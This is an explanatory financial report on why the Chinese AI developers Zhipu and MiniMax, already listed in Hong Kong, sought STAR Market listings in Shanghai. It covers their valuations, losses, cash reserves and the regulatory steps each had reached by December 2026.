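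Many individuals who failed to get Zhipu shares in the Hong Kong offering might have bought them later. Of the 204,871 valid applications, 50,907 succeeded. If each of the other 153,964 applicants had bought the minimum of 100 shares in the market, they would have needed 15.4 million shares, more than the entire early float. At the first-day close, 100 shares cost HK$13,150, which many of them could afford. How many bought is unknown, and some had surely applied only to sell at a quick profit, but the figures make it plausible that ordinary investors could push up the price without any large fund.

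国际投行研究报告 also cites hopes of index membership as a reason for the rise. Funds that copy an index have to buy a share when it joins, and traders often buy beforehand to sell to them. Both companies joined the Hang Seng Tech Index on 8 June, so some of this buying probably took place in late May, when Zhipu's price was rising fastest. Mainland investors could buy Zhipu through Stock Connect only from 8 June, so their purchases by that route cannot have contributed to the gains up to 29 May, though other investors may have bought in expectation of them.

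These explanations complement each other. New products and rising sales gave investors a reason to buy, and they had only two companies of this kind to choose from. With so few shares available, the price had to rise a long way before enough holders would sell. The small float best explains why Zhipu could gain HK$121 billion in a day over a faster version of an existing model. Bloomberg had already reported in February, when the company was worth far less than half as much, that thin trading might be amplifying price moves.

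### Market value compared with revenue

The price-to-sales ratio is a company's market value divided by its annual revenue. Investors often use it for companies that have no profits. The table uses 2025 revenue and, for Zhipu, the closing share price on 22 May.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue in 2025 | $106.6 million (724 million yuan) | $79 million |
| Market value at the offer price | About $6.5 billion | About $6.5 billion |
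| Ratio at the offer price | 61 | 83 |
| Market value in late May | $72.7 billion (22 May) | $33.7 billion (29 May) |
| Ratio in late May | 682 | 427 |

At the high of HK$1,993, Zhipu's ratio passed 1,000. A twelvefold rise in the share price would put the ratio between 740 and 810 at the close on 29 May.

In January investors were paying more for each dollar of MiniMax's revenue than for each dollar of Zhipu's, but by late May they were paying much less. Both rows use each company's 2025 revenue, so the whole increase in the ratio, about elevenfold for Zhipu and fivefold for MiniMax, reflects buyers' higher expectations for the period after 2025.

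Those prices required rapid revenue growth. Lv reports that the brokerage Guosheng Securities considered 75 times 2027 revenue a suitable valuation for Zhipu, which is very generous. To be worth $72.7 billion on that basis, Zhipu would need revenue of about $970 million in 2027, nine times the 2025 figure. To justify its late-May high, it would need around $1.5 billion. For MiniMax, analysts' revenue forecasts at the start of June added up to $219 million for 2026. Using that figure lowers its ratio of market value to revenue from 427 to about 154.

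Revenue from 2025 is a poor base for judging companies that are growing this fast. Both took in more during the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so the ratios in the table were soon out of date. The ratios also don't distinguish profitable revenue from revenue earned at a loss, which matters because running large models for customers is expensive. A ratio of 682 shows that the share price depends almost entirely on future sales, but it doesn't prove that the share is overpriced.

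The market value in the ratio also has a weakness, because the share price came from trading in a float of about 17 million shares. At that price, HK$1,282, Zhipu's 224.5 million unlisted shares made up HK$288 billion of the company's HK$570 billion value.

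## Why both companies wanted mainland investors

Both companies spend several times what they earn, and neither plans to cut back. The day before MiniMax signed its tutoring agreement, Yan Junjie told China Daily that the industry's priority was still faster development rather than profit. Zhipu said in its March results that demand for computing power had exceeded supply since February and it would keep increasing its investment.

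### Revenue, losses and cash

The 2025 figures below come from Knowledge Atlas Technology, as Zhipu was still called in March, and from MiniMax's annual report. The later figures come from both companies' interim results. Zhipu reports in yuan and MiniMax in US dollars, and all amounts are in millions.

| | Zhipu, 2025 (yuan) | Zhipu, first half of 2026 (yuan) | MiniMax, 2025 (US$) | MiniMax, first half of 2026 (US$) |
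| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 724.3 | 953.9 | 79.0 | 116.6 |
| Cost of sales | 427.7 | 702.3 | 59.0 | 95.8 |
| Gross margin | 41.0% | 26.4% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 3,180.4 | 2,131.2 | 252.8 | 296.9 |
| Net loss | 4,718.2 | 2,072.0 | 1,871.6 | 358.0 |
| Adjusted loss | 3,182.0 | 1,964.1 | 250.9 | 293.0 |
| Cash, deposits and financial investments at end of period | 2,745.0 | 4,499.9 | 1,050.3 | 1,322.8 |
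| Bank loans at end of period | 689.5 | 2,224.8 | 35.5 | 133.6 |

The two kinds of loss differ mainly because of how the companies raised money before they listed. Their private investors held shares with a right to repayment in some circumstances, which accounting rules treat as a debt. When that debt grows, the company records a loss without spending cash. MiniMax's value rose so much in 2025 that this loss made up $1.59 billion of its $1.87 billion net loss. The adjusted figure excludes this loss, along with listing costs and share-based pay.

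These debts turned into ordinary shares at the listings, so net losses in the first half of 2026 were 11% lower than a year earlier at MiniMax and 12% lower at Zhipu. Yicai's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026) leads with MiniMax's smaller net loss. But adjusted losses, a closer measure of how much money the companies need, more than doubled at MiniMax and rose by 12% at Zhipu.

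Zhipu's adjusted loss for the half-year was $292 million, almost the same as MiniMax's $293 million, although investors valued Zhipu at more than twice as much in late May. Zhipu's loss is converted at about 6.72 yuan to the dollar, the rate it used in its own results.

Most of the research budget goes on computing. Neither company gives a single total for computing, but their staff pay can be used to estimate the minimum spent on everything except staff. Zhipu paid all its employees 482.1 million yuan in the first half of 2026, including pay in shares. Even if they all worked in research, 77% of the research budget would have gone on other things, and computing is the main one Zhipu names. The same calculation for MiniMax, which paid its staff $68.9 million, also gives 77%.

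Serving customers also takes computing power, which keeps gross margins low. Zhipu's margin fell because its business moved online, where its margin was 24.6%, compared with 37.9% on models it installed for customers. The online margin had improved from 18.9% in 2025. MiniMax's reported margin rose from 12.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026. But the latest margin was roughly half that of the previous six months, which was about 34% when calculated by subtracting the first-half figures from the full-year figures for 2025.

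Higher sales alone will not close the gap soon. In the first half of 2026, research and development cost 8.5 times the gross profit at Zhipu and 14 times at MiniMax. According to Yicai, Yan said in August that MiniMax's annual recurring revenue had passed $800 million, which is about $67 million a month. At a margin of 17.9%, that would leave $12 million a month towards monthly research spending of nearly $50 million. MiniMax hopes to cut the cost of running its next model, M3.1, to about a third of M3's cost at launch. Yan expects this to help margins, but he also plans to use some of the savings to lower prices.

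### How long the money would have lasted

The simplest estimate divides a company's cash by its average adjusted loss per month:

| Decision | Cash, deposits and investments | Adjusted loss per month | Months of cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu first registers for tutoring, April 2025 | 2.42 billion yuan (end of 2024) | 292 million yuan | 8 |
| Zhipu makes its new tutoring arrangement, February 2026 | 7.26 billion yuan (end of 2025, plus Hong Kong proceeds) | 265 million yuan | 27 |
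| MiniMax signs its tutoring agreement, May 2026 | $1.32 billion (30 June 2026) | $49 million | 27 |
| Zhipu's board approves the A-share plan, June 2026 | 4.50 billion yuan (30 June 2026) | 327 million yuan | 14 |

The companies' adjusted losses used to be a fair guide to their cash spending. MiniMax's operations used $279.6 million in cash in 2025, 11% more than its adjusted loss. According to the data site Alpha Spread, Zhipu's operations used 2.25 billion yuan in 2024, 9% less than its adjusted loss.

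In the first half of 2026 the guide broke down. The money that each company actually got through follows from its balance sheet:

Cash spent = cash at the start + money from selling shares + increase in bank loans − cash at the end

Zhipu started the year with 2,745 million yuan, received 4,516 million from its Hong Kong offering before fees, and borrowed 1,535 million from banks. It ended June with 4,500 million, so it spent about 4,300 million, or 716 million a month. At that rate, its remaining cash would have lasted about six months.

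MiniMax's offering raised HK$5.54 billion (about $710 million), including the over-allotment shares, according to a June column on the technology site 钛媒体. By the same calculation, the company was spending $89 million a month and had enough cash for 15 months.

Six months is probably too low an estimate for Zhipu. Its advance payments, mostly for computing, rose by 1.13 billion yuan, and it spent about 360 million on two acquisitions, which it does not have to repeat every half-year. It also had 5.24 billion yuan of unused bank credit at the end of 2025. But its unpaid computing bills roughly doubled to 1.43 billion yuan.

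By these estimates, a cash shortage could explain why Zhipu wanted mainland investors in April 2025, when it had enough cash for about eight months, not counting any private funding it raised during the year. A shortage cannot explain why it wanted them in February 2026, when it had just been paid for its Hong Kong shares and had enough cash for more than two years at its 2025 rate of spending. MiniMax also had comfortable reserves in May, and the 钛媒体 columnist agrees that it had no short-term need for funds. Both companies were planning for money they would need later.

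### A second source of funds

Journalists say the companies wanted mainland investors mainly because they needed money. China Daily says both companies sought long-term access to public markets to pay for computing power, model training and expansion abroad. Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* calls the sector "a frenzied dash for cash" and reports that Zhipu hoped to raise up to 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, more than three times what it raised in its first offering. At the pace of the first half of 2026, 15 billion yuan would cover Zhipu's spending for 21 months, or its adjusted losses for almost four years.

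The companies themselves have said less about their reasons. The passages that 钛媒体 quotes from MiniMax's 31 May announcement cover advisers, approvals and market conditions. Liu writes that MiniMax wanted a higher valuation, more flexible financing and a wider reach for its brand, but does not quote anyone from the company, so these reasons may be the reporter's own.

Both companies could raise money without listing in Shanghai. 배 (2026), in *[中 하드테크 IPO 빅뱅] ⑧'즈푸AI', 20배 급등 투자스토리 이어갈까*, an article for the Korean news agency Newspim, asks why Zhipu did not simply sell more shares in Hong Kong. Zhipu did so in July and raised 27.2 billion yuan, almost twice what it wanted to raise in Shanghai. MiniMax also raised new money in Hong Kong that month.

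Raising money in Shanghai is also slower. A listed company can sell new shares to Hong Kong institutions in a few days, whereas a STAR Market listing involves tutoring, an application, questions from the exchange and registration with the CSRC. If Zhipu had had only enough cash in June to last six months, a Shanghai listing would have been a risky way to raise more.

A second market is more useful as insurance. If share prices in Hong Kong are low when a company needs money for its next model, it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. A company listed in both places can sell shares wherever investors offer better terms. The 钛媒体 columnist makes this case for MiniMax, arguing that Hong Kong prices follow expectations about American interest rates while mainland prices depend more on domestic investors. The protection is incomplete, because bad news about Chinese AI would lower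 share prices in both markets.

### Whether mainland investors would pay more

Analysts and columnists agree that mainland buyers might value the companies more highly. Chelsey Tam, an equity analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Ng in February that A shares still traded at a premium to H shares. She did not say how large the premium was or whether it applied to technology companies.

Ng also compares two indices. By mid-February, Shanghai's STAR 50 had risen more than 9% in 2026, while the Hang Seng Tech Index had fallen almost 3%. The comparison gives some indication of investors' mood but doesn't measure a price gap between the two cities, because the indices contain different companies. The STAR 50 consists largely of chipmakers, while the Hong Kong index includes internet groups such as Alibaba and Tencent. Chipmakers' shares could have risen more than internet companies' shares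 even if every company listed in both cities had the same share price in each.

배 suggests that a gap between the two markets arose because investors in Hong Kong treated Zhipu as a rare chance to own a global AI company, while mainland investors pay extra for companies that make China less dependent on foreign technology. One example is Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that lost money for years and on 30 June became the first STAR Market company worth a trillion yuan. Zhipu might appeal to the same buyers because it comes from Tsinghua University and runs its models on Chinese chips, of which it was using more than 100,000 by August.

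Cambricon's share price shows that mainland investors can value a company highly, but not that they would value Zhipu or MiniMax more highly than Hong Kong investors did. Zhipu was worth HK$1.3 trillion in Hong Kong at its peak in June. Even after a steep fall, its market value of about HK$654 billion was 790 times its 2025 revenue, compared with about 20 times for Anthropic and 65 times for OpenAI. It is hard to argue that Hong Kong investors were undervaluing the company. MiniMax had a better case for being undervalued in May, after its shares had fallen from their March record, but its price-to-sales ratio was still above 400.

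The proper test of whether mainland investors pay more is to compare prices for companies with shares in both markets. SMIC's shares cost more on the mainland, but CATL's have cost more in Hong Kong. A general premium for A shares is therefore weak evidence that mainland investors would pay more for a company that international investors are already eager to own.

Suppose a premium does appear. If Zhipu's H shares are worth 1,000 yuan each and it wants to raise 15 billion yuan, it has to sell 15 million shares at the Hong Kong price, but only 12 million at a 25% premium. The 3 million shares it avoids selling are worth 3 billion yuan at the Hong Kong price, or about nine months of adjusted losses, but are less than 1% of the company.

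The saving also depends on the price at which Zhipu sells the new shares, not their later trading price. Ng notes that shares in the chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX both more than doubled on their first day in Shanghai. Those gains went to investors who bought in the offerings, and the companies could benefit only by selling more shares later.

Zhipu's older shareholders may have more to gain than the company. When a mainland company with H shares lists at home, its unlisted shares normally become A shares, which their owners can sell after a lock-up. A 25% premium on Zhipu's 224.5 million unlisted shares would be worth about 15 times as much as the same premium on 15 million new ones. This potential gain gives the holders a strong interest in a Shanghai listing, though none of the reports on Zhipu's plan mentions it as a motive, and they could instead ask the regulator to let them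 convert their shares for trading in Hong Kong.

The 钛媒体 columnist applies a similar argument to MiniMax, whose roughly 30 institutional backers will eventually want to sell. The argument is less convincing for MiniMax because its backers hold shares in a Cayman Islands company, which they can sell in Hong Kong once their lock-ups end. Also, when SMIC listed in Shanghai, only its newly issued yuan shares traded there. A mainland listing would help MiniMax's early investors mainly by drawing attention to the company.

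### What Stock Connect could not provide

Tam also told Ng that a mainland listing broadens a company's investor base and gives it better access to domestic capital. According to Zhang, MiniMax would give mainland investors a way to invest in AI beyond the chipmakers that dominate the STAR Market.

When the companies decided to seek Shanghai listings, mainland investors could not yet buy their shares through Stock Connect, which gives those investors access to eligible Hong Kong shares. Zhipu became eligible on 8 June, four months after its new tutoring arrangement and a week after its board approved the A-share plan. MiniMax joined the Hang Seng Composite Index at the same time, which is the usual way into Stock Connect, but a company with weighted voting rights must wait six months and a further 20 trading days after its listing. MiniMax could therefore become eligible in August at the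 earliest, more than two months after it signed its tutoring agreement.

The directors would have known that eligibility was coming, but a Shanghai listing would add as buyers the mainland funds that invest only or mainly in A shares, which partly answers the objection. Small savers would gain nothing, because the 500,000-yuan threshold excludes them from both routes.

The shortage of tradable shares was a tighter limit on mainland holdings. 배 names mainland money and foreign investors as the two main forces in the Hong Kong market in 2026, but gives no figure for how much of Zhipu mainland investors held. Only about 17.35 million Zhipu shares could trade in June, so mainland investors could have held at most 3.9% of the company through Stock Connect. When the cornerstone investors' lock-up ended on 8 July, that maximum rose to about 43 million shares, or 9.7%. Actual holdings must have been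 lower, since investors elsewhere also owned some of these shares.

RTHK reported that Zhipu proposed to issue between 9.1 million and 38.8 million A shares. The upper figure is more than twice the number of shares available in Hong Kong in June. A Shanghai offering would give mainland funds a supply of shares as well as permission to buy them.

A more basic drawback of Stock Connect is that a company cannot use it to raise cash directly from mainland investors. It lets them trade only existing shares, so their money goes to the sellers. They cannot use it to subscribe to a Hong Kong IPO or a placing, which is a sale of new shares to selected investors. Their purchases may push up the share price and so help the company sell new shares to other investors on better terms. A Shanghai offering would let the company raise money from mainland investors directly.

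Access to investors was also a reason to start in Hong Kong. Tiger Brokers' *What If KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Had Listed on the STAR Market*, a commentary from January, argues that Hong Kong gave Zhipu a more international set of shareholders than Shanghai could, while the company was looking for customers abroad. It adds that Zhipu could not risk waiting while rivals such as MiniMax hurried to list. That argument is consistent with a later Shanghai listing, because a company that already has international shareholders gains little by adding more but still lacks mainland funds as shareholders.

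### Yuan for spending in China

A company that raises yuan in Shanghai can spend it in China without converting it or taking on exchange-rate risk. This reason is inferred from the companies' accounts. Neither company has stated it, although Tam's remark about domestic capital comes close.

Raising money in yuan suits Zhipu better, because it does most of its business in yuan but received much of the money from its Hong Kong offering in foreign currency, and it does not hedge against changes in exchange rates. In the first half of 2026 its finance costs rose by 80% to 95.9 million yuan, partly because of exchange losses. Even if exchange losses had made up the whole amount, they would have equalled less than 5% of its adjusted loss. Zhipu could also borrow yuan from its banks, and it borrowed another 1.5 billion in the same six months, but it has to repay those loans with interest, unlike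 money from selling shares.

MiniMax needs a mixture of currencies. It earns 61% of its revenue outside mainland China and runs some of its products through subsidiaries in Singapore. Yuan would help pay for the large cluster of Chinese chips that, according to Yicai, it was about to bring online in August. But China's controls on moving money abroad make yuan less convenient for its foreign operations than the Hong Kong dollars it can already raise. Both companies can convert Hong Kong dollars into yuan, so raising yuan directly is convenient but not a strong reason for a second listing.

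### Brand and official support

A Shanghai listing brings publicity in mainland China, which is presumably what Liu means by brand reach. For Zhipu, it might reassure large companies and public bodies that want to run models on their own computers, but that business had shrunk to 13.5% of revenue by the first half of 2026. Programmers who pay for an online service probably care more about the model's quality and price than about where its maker is listed. MiniMax makes most of its sales abroad, so it has even less reason to expect new customers from a Shanghai listing.

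Official support is a more important reason. China Daily, a state newspaper, wrote that Beijing increasingly sees large language models as a strategic technology comparable to semiconductors, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange republished the article on its English website. The authorities were also approving large technology offerings. Lockett, a Reuters columnist, notes that the memory-chip maker ChangXin and the robot maker Unitree had permission to raise at least $4.4 billion and $620 million respectively on the STAR Market. The combined amount was more than double what all companies had raised there so far in 2026.

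A week before those plans came together, on 25 May, the CSRC promised to "resolutely crack down" on three Hong Kong brokerages that it accused of illegal cross-border business. The regulator was closing an unofficial way for mainland savers to buy foreign shares while more technology companies listed on the mainland. The two policies may have had separate purposes, but both would leave more mainland savings available for companies listed in Shanghai.

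It is hard to tell whether Zhipu wanted a Shanghai listing for the official approval it would bring or because a listing had become easier to get. Zhipu already had some state backing. Its Hong Kong cornerstone investors included state-owned capital, and national and local government funds were reportedly among the holders who told Zhipu in July that they meant to keep their shares. It did not need a Shanghai listing to win their support. Zhipu's first mainland plan, in 2025, reportedly drew no response from the CSRC. Since then, the authorities had become more likely to let a loss-making AI developer list, helped by new Shanghai rules for such companies. This change explains the timing better than the motive, since Zhipu already wanted mainland money in April 2025.

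### Limits on American money

American restrictions could be another reason to look for investors in China. A US rule kept American investors out of Zhipu's Hong Kong offering, and the company is on a US trade blacklist.

The US restrictions do not seem to have been decisive. If they had been, Zhipu should have wanted a Shanghai listing much more than MiniMax did, but MiniMax started preparing for one within five months even though it could sell shares to American institutions. Zhipu also found plenty of buyers without Americans. The US rule exempts most purchases of shares that already trade on an exchange, so it limits American money for new offerings more than American ownership.

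The restrictions matter more as a future risk. Washington could tighten them or treat MiniMax as it has treated Zhipu. Directors who worry about that have a reason to seek investors whom the US government cannot exclude. The argument is sensible, but neither company has made it publicly, and it is already part of the case for a second source of funds.

### Whether MiniMax copied Zhipu

Zhipu cannot have taken the idea from MiniMax, since it first registered for tutoring more than a year before MiniMax signed its agreement.

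MiniMax may also have copied Zhipu. It signed its agreement three and a half months after Zhipu's new arrangement became public. Chinese companies more often list on the mainland first and in Hong Kong afterwards, and Ng described Zhipu as the first of the recent Hong Kong technology listings to try the reverse. By May, MiniMax's directors had seen a close rival do this and had seen its share price rise sharply in the meantime.

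The wider rush to Shanghai suggests that companies were responding to shared conditions rather than following Zhipu. The exchange approved ChangXin's 29.5 billion yuan offering in the last week of May, as Zhang reports, and was due to consider Unitree's application on 1 June. Kunlunxin, Baidu's AI chip business, was also seeking a mainland listing. These companies make memory chips, robots and processors, and could see without Zhipu's example that technology shares were rising and that the authorities were approving offerings. But ChangXin and Unitree were going public for the first time, so their offerings don't explain why a company with a five-month-old Hong Kong listing would want another.

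MiniMax and Zhipu had listed a day apart, were losing the same amount of money and were buying computing power for the same kind of product, so they could easily have reached the same decision separately. A purely financial explanation is a little less likely because MiniMax had enough cash for at least 15 months and could raise more in Hong Kong.

Competition connects the two explanations. If Zhipu raised 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, it could train larger models or cut its prices, and MiniMax would have to keep up whether or not it had previously wanted a mainland listing. Starting the tutoring process cost MiniMax little and did not oblige it to sell shares, so it could see how regulators treated Zhipu before deciding whether to list.

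## The steps to a Shanghai listing and how far each company has got

Signing a tutoring agreement is the first of nine steps towards trading shares in Shanghai, so MiniMax could sign one and then wait before taking the next. By early December 2026 Zhipu had finished its tutoring and won its shareholders' approval, but the exchange had probably not yet accepted an application from it. MiniMax was still in tutoring when its adviser last reported, in October.

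| Step | Who decides | What they check | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tutoring agreement | The company and a securities firm | Whether they want to work together | No limit |
| Filing | Local CSRC office | Whether the papers are complete | Within five working days of the agreement |
| Tutoring and progress reports | The securities firm, under the local office's supervision | Accounts, internal controls, management | Normally at least three months, with a report each quarter |
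| Acceptance of the tutoring | Local CSRC office | Whether the securities firm did its job | 20 working days |
| Board and shareholder votes | Directors, then shareholders | The terms of the offering | At any time before the application |
| Application | Shanghai Stock Exchange | Whether the papers are complete | Five working days |
| Questions and committee review | Exchange staff, then the listing committee | Whether the company qualifies and discloses enough | First questions within 20 working days |
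| Registration | CSRC in Beijing | The exchange's review and the company's disclosure | 20 working days |
| Pricing and trading | The company and its underwriters | What investors will pay | Within 12 months of registration |

The time limits come from the CSRC's tutoring rules and its 2023 rules on registering share offerings. The exchange and the CSRC together have three months to deal with an application, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions, which can be another three months.

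Actual times vary widely. SMIC, which was already listed in Hong Kong, started trading in Shanghai in July 2020, 45 days after the exchange accepted its application. The chip designer Moore Threads took just over five months in 2025.

### Tutoring

During tutoring, a securities firm reviews the company's accounts, ownership and internal controls and asks it to fix any problems. The firm also teaches the directors, senior managers and largest shareholders the duties of a listed company. The firm normally sponsors the application afterwards and can be liable if the prospectus is false, so it has good reason to find problems early. The CSRC's Beijing office oversees Zhipu's tutoring, and its Shanghai office oversees MiniMax's.

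The filing is largely a formality. MiniMax signed with CITIC Securities and filed on the same day, 29 May, and the Shanghai office accepted the papers at once, according to 东方财富网. The CSRC made the agreement public on Saturday 30 May, China Daily reported, and MiniMax announced it in Hong Kong on Sunday 31 May. Zhang reported that MiniMax had yet to confirm where it would list, although most observers expected the STAR Market. MiniMax named the STAR Market in its Sunday announcement.

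Zhipu has started tutoring twice. It signed its first agreement with CICC on 31 March 2025 and could have applied to list by the end of that year, according to Chang and Li (2025), in *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO*. It listed in Hong Kong instead. In February 2026 it withdrew the 2025 filing and registered a new one, adding Guotai Haitong as a second adviser beside CICC, according to Deep News' *AI Firm's Stock Soars 138% in Five Days, A-Share Listing Advances* (2026). (Liu dates Zhipu's filing with CICC to the end of April, which fits neither the 2025 filing nor the new one.)

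Guotai Haitong had more STAR Market experience than any other securities firm. Deep News reported that it had sponsored 19 of the board's 101 listings in the previous three years, compared with 12 for CICC.

By the time Zhipu reached the acceptance stage in June, CICC had ended its tutoring and Guotai Haitong was the only adviser, according to Caixin's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026). The article gives no reason. CICC's departure is surprising because it had been the sole sponsor of Zhipu's Hong Kong listing, but the change does not seem to have delayed the tutoring.

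Companies often withdraw a filing only because they have changed their plans or their adviser. Suiyuan, a Chinese designer of AI chips, went through five periods of tutoring with CICC, withdrew its filing in October 2025 and registered again with CITIC Securities. By February 2026 it had applied to the STAR Market and was answering the exchange's questions, Deep News reported.

At the acceptance stage, the local CSRC office checks whether the securities firm has done its work and whether the company's leaders understand the rules. It can ask for more work, but it does not judge whether the company qualifies to list. Zhipu's status on the CSRC's website changed to this stage on 17 June, as 财经网 also reported, about four months after the new filing. 可 (2026) wrote in *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”；美图推出8款AI新品* that Zhipu still needed the exchange's approval and CSRC registration, so its listing remained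 uncertain.

Three weeks later, some media articles reported that Zhipu had withdrawn from tutoring. Zhipu denied this on 7 July. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Clarification Announcement* (2026) said the articles were inaccurate and did not reflect "the actual sequence of events", and suggested that malicious speculation was involved. The company pointed to the CSRC's website, which showed that the tutoring was complete.

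The articles may have wrongly described the withdrawal of the 2025 filing, or CICC's later departure, as the end of the whole plan. This is a guess, but it fits Zhipu's complaint about the sequence of events. Investors had reason to be nervous that day, because the cornerstone investors could start selling their shares the day after.

MiniMax had more tasks to finish. CITIC Securities' second progress report covers 10 July to 13 October. In that period, 东方财富网 reported, the firm investigated MiniMax, held classes and met regularly with the other advisers. It also had MiniMax set business goals and plan how to spend the money from an offering.

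The same report found that MiniMax had a governance structure and internal rules but could still improve how it applied them. Tutoring reports often contain such remarks, so this one is weak evidence of a serious problem. For the next period, CITIC Securities planned to work further on governance with MiniMax's lawyers and the accounting firm EY, and to prepare for acceptance. 东方财富网 took the mention of acceptance to mean that the tutoring was in its second half.

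By 13 October, MiniMax had been in tutoring for four and a half months, slightly longer than Zhipu took to get from its second filing, in February, to the acceptance stage. But Zhipu had a head start. Its first filing had already been open for ten months, so Guotai Haitong could build on CICC's work.

### Votes by directors and shareholders

Companies can hold their board and shareholder votes before or after the tutoring ends. Zhipu's directors voted unanimously for the A-share plan on 1 June, before the acceptance stage on 17 June, and its shareholders approved it on 22 June.

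The shareholders' vote was a special resolution, which under Chinese company law needs two-thirds of the votes cast. The founders and their allies held 29.8% of the shares, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026). (The Sci-Tech Board is another English name for the STAR Market.) They could not pass the plan alone, but they would have had more than a third of the votes, enough to block it, unless holders of almost 90% of the shares took part.

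Investors had to register their H shares by 15 June to vote on the company's plan to seek a mainland listing. Those who bought during the following week, as the price climbed to its peak, were too late to vote on the terms, which other shareholders approved.

Zhipu's shareholders were voting on a package that covered the sale of new shares, plans for dividends and for supporting the share price during the three years after the listing, and a requirement that new shareholders bear their part of the company's accumulated losses. The directors argued that a dual listing would give Zhipu more sources of finance and make long-term planning more flexible. The accompanying changes to Zhipu's constitution take effect only if it completes the offering.

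MiniMax has not held an equivalent vote. At the time of its preliminary proposal, its advisers were still assessing whether it met the STAR Market's requirements, Lin reported.

MiniMax (2026) announced on 31 May that a firm plan may need further votes by the board and shareholders. Yan Junjie controls more than 70% of the votes on most matters, so he could probably pass an ordinary resolution to issue shares without anyone else's support. But a Shanghai listing would probably also require changes to the company's constitution. Hong Kong's rules give every share one vote on such changes, so Yan would have only about a quarter of the votes.

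### The exchange's questions

An application to the exchange includes a draft prospectus, audited accounts and reports from the sponsor, lawyers and accountants. The exchange can refuse to accept it if documents are missing. Once the exchange accepts an application, it publishes the draft prospectus on its website, and later adds its questions and the answers.

The exchange's staff then ask whether the company qualifies, whether its accounts are reliable and whether investors can understand its risks. An applicant needs to meet only one of the STAR Market's listing standards. Developers of large models can apply under the fifth, which does not require profits. In June, the Shanghai Stock Exchange announced guidelines on how they can use it (*SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set of*, 2026).

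Investment bankers told Deep News that companies like these should expect especially detailed questions about their technology, commercial prospects and handling of data. One said that the current opportunity to list does not mean standards are lower.

Zhipu would have to answer awkward questions about its programming tool ZCode. Reports emerged in September that ZCode had been uploading users' code without telling them, according to a 4 October commentary by the East Money account 国际投行研究报告. The account also predicts that the exchange will ask why Zhipu needs money from Shanghai after raising so much in Hong Kong.

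Zhipu should find the question about money easier to answer than the one about users' code. It can point to its spending on computing, although it would have to show that it needs more money than it has already raised. The question about code is harder to settle with figures, since large companies may hesitate to give their programs to a supplier they do not trust.

When the staff have finished, members of the exchange's listing committee meet to decide whether the company qualifies. They can approve the application, reject it or postpone a decision. Most unsuccessful applicants withdraw before this meeting because the questions become too difficult or their results worsen. Withdrawing an application is more serious than leaving tutoring, because regulators can still punish the company or its sponsor for false statements in it.

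Applicants also face a queue. Deep News counted 39 STAR Market applications in progress on 13 February, more than a year's worth of listings at the average pace of the previous three years. But the exchange does not have to take applications strictly in order, and SMIC's rapid listing suggests that a company the authorities consider important can move much faster.

### Registration, pricing and trading

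After the committee approves a company, the exchange sends the application to the CSRC. The CSRC relies largely on the exchange's review, but it can ask further questions, send the case back or refuse to register the offering. A company rejected by the exchange or the CSRC must wait six months before applying again.

Registration allows a company to sell its shares but does not set the date or price of the sale. Zhipu plans to sell within 12 months of registration. Its board and lead underwriter would normally set the price after asking funds and other professional investors for bids. Members of the public with STAR Market accounts could then apply online at that price, and selected strategic investors could receive shares separately.

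An offering can still fail at this stage if too few investors bid or if the price would leave the company below the minimum market value for its listing standard. The second is unlikely for companies as large as Zhipu and MiniMax. Zhipu's lead underwriter has to buy any shares left unsold. Trading usually starts within a few weeks of registration. It took five weeks for Moore Threads and less than three for SMIC.

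### Why tutoring does not commit a company

A tutoring agreement is a contract for advice. It does not set a number of shares, a price or a date, or oblige the company to apply to an exchange. Companies must complete tutoring before they can apply, so one that only wants the option of a mainland listing signs the same kind of agreement as one that has decided to list.

In its announcement, MiniMax defined the proposed shares as ones that it "may" issue, and warned that the plan might change or never happen. Wang and Woo reported for Reuters that any offering would depend on market conditions as well as approvals. Companies routinely print such warnings, so the wording alone does not suggest that MiniMax was hesitant. The lack of a vote on any terms is better evidence that it had not made a final decision.

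Zhipu has gone further than MiniMax, but it too can still abandon its plan. When its board approved the plan, the company warned that there was "no assurance" that the offering would proceed and that it had signed no definitive agreement for the offering. The shareholders' vote authorizes the directors to sell A shares but does not require them to. Zhipu could let that authority expire, withdraw an application or leave a registration unused.

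A company that stops during tutoring would already have paid its advisers and used up months of its managers' time, and investors might suspect that the regulators had found a problem. Zhipu's quick denial in July suggests that it took that suspicion seriously. Abandoning tutoring can still do less damage than withdrawing an application, because the public sees only short progress reports rather than hundreds of pages of questions and answers.

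### The position in early December

The exchange had not accepted an application from Zhipu by 4 October, according to 国际投行研究报告. In mid-October 东方财富网 described Zhipu's tutoring as complete and mentioned no application. There was still no news of one by early December. Chinese financial media had reported each of Zhipu's earlier steps within a day or so, so the exchange had probably not accepted an application by then.

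More than five months had passed since Zhipu reached the acceptance stage in mid-June, a long wait for a company that had seemed to be in a hurry. Moore Threads had its application accepted within weeks of finishing its tutoring. Zhipu has not given a reason for waiting, but the money it raised in Hong Kong from July made a Shanghai offering less urgent, and the later fall in its share price made one less attractive.

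Zhipu may also have been further along than the public could see. Since 2025 the exchange has offered some technology companies a confidential review of their draft documents before they formally apply. The memory-chip maker ChangXin used this review, and the exchange published the questions and answers only after accepting its formal application. If Zhipu did the same, several months without public updates would be normal.

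Two deadlines limit how long Zhipu can wait. The acceptance of its tutoring is valid for 12 months, so it would have to apply by about mid-June 2027 or repeat that stage. Its shareholders' approval also lasts 12 months, until 22 June 2027. If Zhipu's application moved at the pace of Moore Threads', the exchange would have to accept it by 15 January 2027 for trading to start before that approval expires. Zhipu could ask shareholders for an extension, as companies with slow applications often do.

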